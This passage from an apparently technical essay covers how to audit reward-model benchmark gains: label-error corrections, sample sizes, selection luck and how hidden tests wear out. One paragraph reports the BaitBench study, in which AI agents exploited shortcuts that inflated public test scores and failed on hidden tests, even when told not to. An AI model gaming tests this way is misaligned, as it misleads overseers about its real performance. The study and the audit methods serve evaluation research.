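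Best-of-n misses the problem because many solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and approving them doesn't lower a reward model's score. ProcessBench includes 521 such solutions. The model trained on human labels caught the error in about 33% of them, and Skywork's 7B process reward model in about 16%. Four of the open process reward models that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They were mostly judging the final answer, as an ordinary reward model does. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), process reward models still give too much credit to wrong steps, partly because their training data has more correct steps than incorrect ones.

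Best-of-8 is a fair audit for someone who only needs correct final answers, but not for someone who wants to know whether a reward model can check reasoning. The two goals need not conflict. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B model only on solutions for which the continuations and the judge agreed on where the error was, and it scored 67.6 on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench.

### What each kind of check costs

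Running RewardBench 2 on a typical 8B reward model takes about 8 minutes. Each of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, which is more than 5,000 times the benchmark's GPU time if the benchmark runs on one GPU. The nine runs with well-matched reward models used about 6,900 GPU-hours and produced final scores within 1.2 points of each other. That seems like too much compute for ranking decent reward models. Developers learned more from the runs with mismatched reward models, because they could not have predicted from the benchmark scores that the top-scoring one would barely help.

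Best-of-n takes much less compute because the language model writes its answers once and every reward model can score the same set. Scoring 16 answers per question takes little compute, but measuring overoptimization the way Kim and colleagues did requires over 500,000 scored answers per reward model. Best-of-n also fails to predict PPO results when the reward model and language model are mismatched.

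Using human votes avoids relying on public tests that a language model may have memorized, but precise results require many votes. Frick and colleagues collected an average of about 2,000 comparisons per model and still had a margin of error of 10 Arena points. Halving that margin would take about four times as many comparisons. They had the resources to test only nine reward models, with one language model and one training method.

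## Designing an audit for a reward model, with a worked example

Training a language model with every new reward model is too expensive to be a routine check. A separate audit test costs much less because auditors only have to write and label pairs of answers and run the reward models on them. Suppose a developer's old reward model correctly ranks 85% of the roughly 3,000 pairs in a public benchmark, and the new one 93%. The auditors want to know how much of the 8-point gain reflects better judgment.

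### Stating the target

The auditors should write down the target before they write any questions. "Good judgment" is too vague. A more useful target would be "For mathematics questions that people send to a chatbot, the reward model prefers the answer with correct reasoning and a correct result, whatever its length or layout." This settles some disputes in advance. Because layout shouldn't matter, a model that judges well only in the benchmark's usual layout has a real fault. If users often ask for proofs and the benchmark has none, proofs belong in the audit.

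Auditors should also decide in advance which models to compare and how large a shortfall would matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach to measuring changes in a model's behavior, with limits fixed beforehand for what counts as "no difference". Without such limits, an auditor who finds no significant shortfall might report that the whole gain carried over, even though the test was too small to detect one.

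### Three sets of pairs

Next, the auditors list patterns that recur in the public benchmark, such as the boxed answers in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports another, which is that GPT-4 decided which answer was better for some of RewardBench's harder chat prompts. This favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. A simple program can help find such patterns. If it picks the right answer much more than half the time using only length and formatting, the benchmark contains a cue that a reward model could learn.

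The auditors then write three sets of new pairs and report a separate result for each.

| Set | Content | Format | What a missing gain suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh pairs | Same topics as the benchmark | Same as the benchmark | Contamination, or luck in choosing the model |
| Style items | Same as the fresh pairs | Recurring features removed | Coaching, if the gain does appear on the fresh pairs |
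| Content items | Parts of the target that the benchmark leaves out | Varied | A narrow improvement, possibly from reallocation |

The fresh pairs serve the same purpose as the parallel test form in the 1991 district study, where pupils did about as well on new questions in the familiar format. Without these pairs, an auditor couldn't tell whether a low score on the style items came from the format or from the unfamiliar questions.

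Writing good pairs means discarding many drafts. For RM-Bench's chat section, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write correct answers to 519 factual prompts and then insert errors into copies of them. Human annotators checked that each original answer was correct and that each copy contained the intended error. Only 183 prompts remained. At that rate, 1,200 finished pairs would require about 3,400 prompts.

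### Finding the normal gap

The two tests may differ in difficulty, so the auditors run both on reward models released before the benchmark, whose developers could not have tuned them to it. If these models average 80% on the benchmark and 66% on the audit test, the normal gap is 14 points.

Auditors should also check how the gap changes as models improve. If older models that score 10 points higher on the benchmark score only 8 points higher on the audit test, the normal transfer slope is 0.8. An 8-point gain on the benchmark should then produce a gain of about 6.4 points on the audit test, even without inflation.

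There may be few older models, and most will be weaker than the ones under audit. The auditors can also train reference models, using recent base models and preference data that nobody chose with the benchmark in mind, though the base models may already have seen benchmark text. Sibling models that share training data, like the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, provide another comparison.

### How many pairs the audit needs

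If both reward models rank a pair correctly, or both get it wrong, the pair tells us nothing about which model is better. Let b be the number of pairs that only the new model gets right, c the number that only the old one gets right, and n the total. The share on which they disagree is p = (b + c) / n, and

$$\text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p-\text{gain}^2}{n}}$$

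The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of a given size g, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gain. This requires

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p-g^2}{g^2}$$

If the models disagree on 20% of pairs, detecting a 5-point gain takes 7.85 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620 pairs. Detecting that the audit gain is 5 points smaller than the public gain requires subtracting one uncertain number from another, which doubles the variance. Each test then needs about 1,240 pairs.

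| Models disagree on | Size to detect | Pairs needed for a gain | Pairs on each test for a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 310 | 610 |
| 20% | 5 points | 620 | 1,240 |
| 30% | 5 points | 930 | 1,870 |
| 10% | 3 points | 860 | 1,730 |
| 20% | 3 points | 1,740 | 3,470 |
| 30% | 3 points | 2,610 | 5,220 |

The number depends on which models one compares. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an example from video question answering, where a 3.0-point gain between two systems that rarely disagreed was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain between two that often disagreed.

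Auditors can't choose the size of the public benchmark. With 2,985 public pairs and 20% disagreement, about 780 audit pairs are enough to detect a 5-point shortfall. With the 350 JudgeBench pairs used so far, no audit is large enough, because random variation in the public gain alone hides any shortfall below about 6.7 points. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that JudgeBench also has 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The combined 620 pairs are just enough to detect a 5-point gain, but no audit of realistic size could use them to detect a 5-point shortfall.

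Showing that a gain carried over in full is even harder. If the true shortfall is zero, the auditors need about 8,600 pairs on each test to have an 80% chance of establishing that it is under 2 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models' results question by question whenever both answer the same questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied this method to 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard and found that it typically cut the required number of questions by more than half. Kotawala also warns that several common sample-size calculators make it easy to underestimate that number. Comparing models with accuracies of 65% and 60% whose results have a correlation of 0.30 requires 1,028 questions, but adjusting the calculator's output in the obvious way gives 515.

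Large benchmarks can also be too small for the comparisons people make. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, could not reliably detect four of the nine gaps between neighboring models in its top ten. Accounting for similarities between questions on the same subject raised that number to six.

Auditors comparing only two reward models can also label fewer pairs. They can use the scores to find the pairs where the models disagree about which answer is better, then label only those. If the models disagree on 20% of 1,200 pairs, only 240 need labels, and the auditors could afford to have several experts label each one. They would still need the other labels to calculate the models' overall accuracy or to test a third model.

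Several versions of one question provide less information than the same number of separate questions. If the auditors write three versions of each pair, and the gains on versions of the same pair have a correlation of 0.5, then 1,200 pairs provide only as much information as 600 independent ones. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error about three times too small on one reading test. One remedy, used in *A Calibrated Instrument*, is to resample whole questions with all their versions when estimating the standard error.

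Generative reward models add another source of noise because they can give different verdicts on the same pair. Averaging several verdicts per pair reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from 1 to 10 answers per question reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Scalar models give the same score each time, so repeating the test gives no new information.

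### Wrong labels can look like inflation

Wrong labels affect an audit the same way voter disagreement affected the LMArena results. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of e + (1 − 2e)a, so a true gain shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels wrong, a true gain of 5 points looks like 4, and detecting it takes about 970 pairs instead of 620. With 25% wrong, the audit would show half of the true gain, so if the public labels were all correct, the transfer ratio would be 0.5 even without any inflation.

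Dividing the measured gain by 1 − 2e undoes the shrinkage. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a more general formula for labelers that make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Dividing also enlarges the chance error. When 40% of labels are wrong, the correction multiplies both the gain and its error by five, so very poor labels still give an imprecise estimate.

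The error rate can be hard to establish. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 18.4% of labels as wrong in a random sample from the test portion of HH-RLHF, a widely used human preference dataset. An error rate that high would shrink gains by more than a third. But of the 191 errors that Gemini confirmed in the study, all three AI judges agreed on only 38.

Evidence about the accuracy of RewardBench's labels conflicts too. Land and Bikel explain that for some of the chat labels, its makers chose two chatbots with very different win rates and generally labeled the stronger one's answer as better. They checked the labels manually but had no detailed criteria. One prompt told the chatbot to play a climber on the summit of Everest, and the answer labeled better began by explaining that an AI has no emotions. Yet in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward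 Modeling* (2025), three annotators checked 50 RewardBench questions that strong models often got wrong, and their majority vote agreed with 98% of the labels. Both results could be right if most of those 50 questions came from outside the chat sections.

A comparison of two models depends on the label error rate among the pairs on which they disagree. These pairs are probably harder to label. If 10% of all labels are wrong but 20% of the labels on these pairs are wrong, the correct factor is 0.6 rather than 0.8.

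The correction also assumes the errors don't favor either model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one correction for several models works only if the labeler makes the same kinds of errors on all of them. If an AI labeler shares the new reward model's bias toward long answers, its errors would raise the audit gain and hide inflation. People should therefore label at least a sample of the disagreeing pairs without seeing which model preferred which answer.

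### Luck in choosing the best model

Reporting only the best of many checkpoints also inflates scores on RewardBench 2. If 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80%, each score on the benchmark's 1,865 questions has a standard error of about 0.93 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors, or about 1.7 points, above the true accuracy.

If the versions come from one training run and any two disagree on only 5% of questions, the winner gains about 0.7 points from luck. A fresh audit test removes this luck because it wasn't used to choose the winner. The auditors should therefore choose the model before running the audit. If they test all 20 versions and report the best audit score, they add the same kind of luck to their result.

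### The worked audit

The auditors test the two reward models on 1,200 style items. The new model is right on 828 and the old one on 792. They disagree on 240 pairs. The new model is right on 138 of these and the old one on 102. Experts recheck 100 of the 240 labels and find 10 wrong. The table applies the same 10% error rate to the other pairs as an assumption.

| | Old model | New model | Gain |
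|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 85.0 | 93.0 | 8.0 |
| Style items, as labeled | 66.0 | 69.0 | 3.0 |
| Style items, corrected for label errors | 70.0 | 73.75 | 3.75 |

The corrected gain and the transfer ratio are

$$\frac{3}{1-2\times0.10}=3.75, \qquad \frac{3.75}{8}=0.47$$

The measured gain has a standard error of √((0.20 − 0.0009) / 1,200), or 1.29 points, so its 95% range is about 0.5 to 5.5 points. Correcting for label errors changes the range to 0.6 to 6.9 points. Dividing by 8 gives a transfer ratio of about 0.07 to 0.86.

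This range treats the public gain as exact. If the models also disagree on 20% of the public pairs, allowing for chance variation in the public gain widens the range only slightly, to between 0.07 and 0.90. The estimated label error rate is also uncertain, but this matters less, since a true rate anywhere from 4% to 16% would put the ratio between 0.41 and 0.55. The experts could remove much of this uncertainty by rechecking the other 140 disagreeing pairs.

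The range excludes both 0 and 1, so the new model is probably better on the style items, but its gain there is probably smaller than on the benchmark. The auditors can't say with any confidence whether a tenth of the gain carried over or four fifths. They would need about 4,800 pairs to halve the width of the range. If earlier audits have shown how much of a gain usually carries over, the auditors could also shrink this ratio toward that average, as with the state test gains.

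They also can't say that the missing 4.25 points are inflation. If older, untuned models have a normal transfer slope of 0.8, the expected audit gain is 6.4 points, which is inside the range of 0.6 to 6.9, so the audit hasn't shown any inflation. If the normal slope were 1, the expected gain would be 8 points, which is above that range, and the audit would have shown some inflation.

The public benchmark needs the same corrections. If 5% of its labels are wrong at random, the true public gain is 8 / 0.9, or 8.9 points, and the ratio falls to 0.42. If the new model was the best of 20 independent versions, luck accounts for about 0.9 of its 8 points, and removing it raises the ratio to 0.53. The auditors should publish these alternatives alongside the main result, because none is obviously correct.

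The fresh pairs help explain the shortfall. If the new model's corrected gain is 7 points on them but only 3.75 on the same pairs without the usual format, the model probably depends on the format. If the gain is about 4 points in both cases, contamination or selection is a better explanation. Neither result shows whether the new model would be better for training a particular language model, because that also depends on how well the reward model and the language model match.

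### Gains near the ceiling

The transfer ratio of 0.47 divides the audit gain (70 to 73.75) by the public gain (85 to 93), which treats a percentage point as worth the same at both levels. That is doubtful, because the public gain eliminates more than half of the old model's errors, while the audit gain eliminates an eighth of them. The bell-curve formula used earlier for ImageNet is one way to adjust for this. In its units, the public gain is 0.44 and the audit gain is 0.11, so the transfer ratio falls to 0.25.

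Neither number is the correct one. The bell curve is an assumption about how the difficulty of pairs varies, and near 100% accuracy the result is very sensitive to label errors. If 5% of the public labels are wrong, the new model's true public accuracy is almost 98%, and the ratio in bell-curve units falls to 0.14. It is better to compare models on tests where both score well below 100%.

The method that Ho used to compare state and national tests doesn't depend on the scale. It converts the probability that a random pupil from the second test outscores one from the first into a distance between two bell curves:

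$$V = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}\big(P(X_2 > X_1)\big)$$

where X₁ and X₂ are random scores from the first and second tests, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Stretching or squeezing the score scale doesn't change the result as long as higher scores remain higher. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, give a simulated example in which the share of pupils above one pass mark rises by 21 points and the share above another falls by 3. The probability is 61%, so V is 0.40 whichever pass mark one prefers. Ho (2009), in *A Nonparametric Framework for Comparing Trends and Gaps Across Tests*, extends the approach to gaps between groups.

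Auditors could use V to compare generations of reward models. Suppose they take 20 models from before the benchmark's release and 20 from after, and compare each new one with each old one, for 400 comparisons. If the new models win 75% of the comparisons on the benchmark and 60% on the audit test, V is 0.95 on the benchmark and 0.36 on the audit test. The benchmark squeezes high scores together, but this doesn't affect V unless models tie at the top.

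This can show whether a whole generation's gains carried over, but not whether one developer's did. With 20 models in each group, the winning percentages have standard errors of about 9 points, and more if many models share a base model. Noise also pulls the percentage toward 50%, so a small audit test would show a smaller improvement than a large benchmark even if nobody had tuned for either.

### How a hidden test wears out

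Keeping the audit pairs secret doesn't protect them if developers can test as many models as they like, because every score reveals a little about the labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50% and combines them by majority vote. Each set kept matches slightly more labels than average by chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

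With 1,200 hidden pairs and 200 random submissions, I estimate that the combined entry would score about 59%, though its true accuracy is 50%. The attacker doesn't need to see the pairs, because a program can give each answer a score that is effectively random but fixed for that text. Rounding the published scores to the nearest percentage point would not stop the attack, which still works when every score is off by up to 1/√n, or 2.9 points for 1,200 pairs.

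Developers can accidentally cause a milder version of this. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random features and a coin-toss label. The analyst kept the features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and built a classifier from 500 of them. It scored over 63% on the hidden set, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The hidden set was no longer a valid final test because the analyst had used it to choose the features.

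Their remedy is a reusable holdout, a program that controls the analyst's access to the hidden data. It compares each model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data. If the two are within a set margin, such as 4 points, the program returns only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The program also adds noise to the margin so that an analyst can't find its exact value.

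In an audit, the program could start from the score that the public benchmark and the normal gap predict, and use its budget only when the real audit score differs. However, the mathematical guarantee requires an impractical amount of data. By the paper's formula, keeping 100 answers within 5 points of the truth, with a budget of 10 and 95% confidence, would take about 55 million hidden items. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation and still prevented the overfitting.

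Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. A developer sees a new score only if it beats that developer's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the Ladder repeats the old score, so an attacker can't spot small lucky gains and build on them. In the version for practical use, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two entries' scores. If the entries disagree on 20% of 1,200 pairs, the margin is 1.3 points, so a model that improves from 73.0 to 74.0 would still show 73.0.

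The Ladder suits a public leaderboard better than an audit. If a new reward model did worse than the old one, the Ladder would repeat the old score and hide the decline, the result an auditor most needs to publish. Developers can also get around it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

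Overfitting may be milder in practice than under these attacks. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 entries from 200 teams in a competition to predict the quality of photographs and found little overfitting to the public leaderboard. They suggest that people who only check whether their latest entry clearly beats the previous one already roughly follow the Ladder's rule. This may also help explain why years of tuning caused so little overfitting to ImageNet.

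That may change as AI agents take over more of the tuning. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a shortcut that raised the public test score but didn't work on a hidden test. AI judges classified 57% of the runs as exploiting a shortcut, and telling the agents not to reduced the rate by only 6 points. In tasks scored by accuracy, the median drop from the public test to the hidden one was 25 points in runs judged to exploit a shortcut and 0.5 in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but it shows how clearly a hidden test can expose such shortcuts.

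For a reward model audit, I would limit access. The auditors run each released model once and never test unfinished versions. If a developer could test five equally good, independent versions on 1,200 pairs and keep the best score, it would gain about 1.5 points by luck. After a set number of runs, the auditors retire the pairs and write new ones. States reuse some old questions to link their tests, but the auditors don't need to, because they can run the older reward models on the new pairs.

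### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A secret test is hard for anyone but its makers to check. Outsiders found the faulty labels and the boxed answers in RewardBench because they could download it. If RewardBench had been private, its makers might still not know about either problem.

How far readers can trust the private tests described earlier depends heavily on who holds them. GSM1k was unpublished at first, but its creators were testing other companies' models and described how they matched its difficulty to GSM8K. Skywork tested its own reward models on its own unpublished pairs, so readers have to trust the company about both the questions and the results. BaitBench's hidden tests are less of a problem because the data is synthetic and the researchers published how they generated it.

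NAEP offers a workable compromise. According to Thiessen and colleagues, teachers can't see its questions beforehand, and the federal government hires the staff who give the test and releases some questions afterwards. Auditors of reward models could publish their target, labeling rules and a few sample pairs at the start, and release each set of test pairs when they retire it. Outsiders could then check the old labels and recalculate the results. To prove that they hadn't changed the pairs, the auditors could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file at the start.

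Until the hidden pairs are released, nobody outside the audit can catch a mistake. An independent reviewer with access to the pairs could check for mistakes in the meantime, at some risk of a leak. The auditors could also publish which numbered pairs each model got right, without the text. Others could then recalculate the standard errors, but an attacker would learn more than from a total score.

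The test pairs are also harder to keep secret when a reward model is available only through a company's servers, because auditors have to send the company every pair. They can run a downloadable model on their own computers. Auditors should use a separate set of pairs for server-only models and retire it sooner, unless the company agrees not to store the pairs and the auditors can verify that it doesn't.
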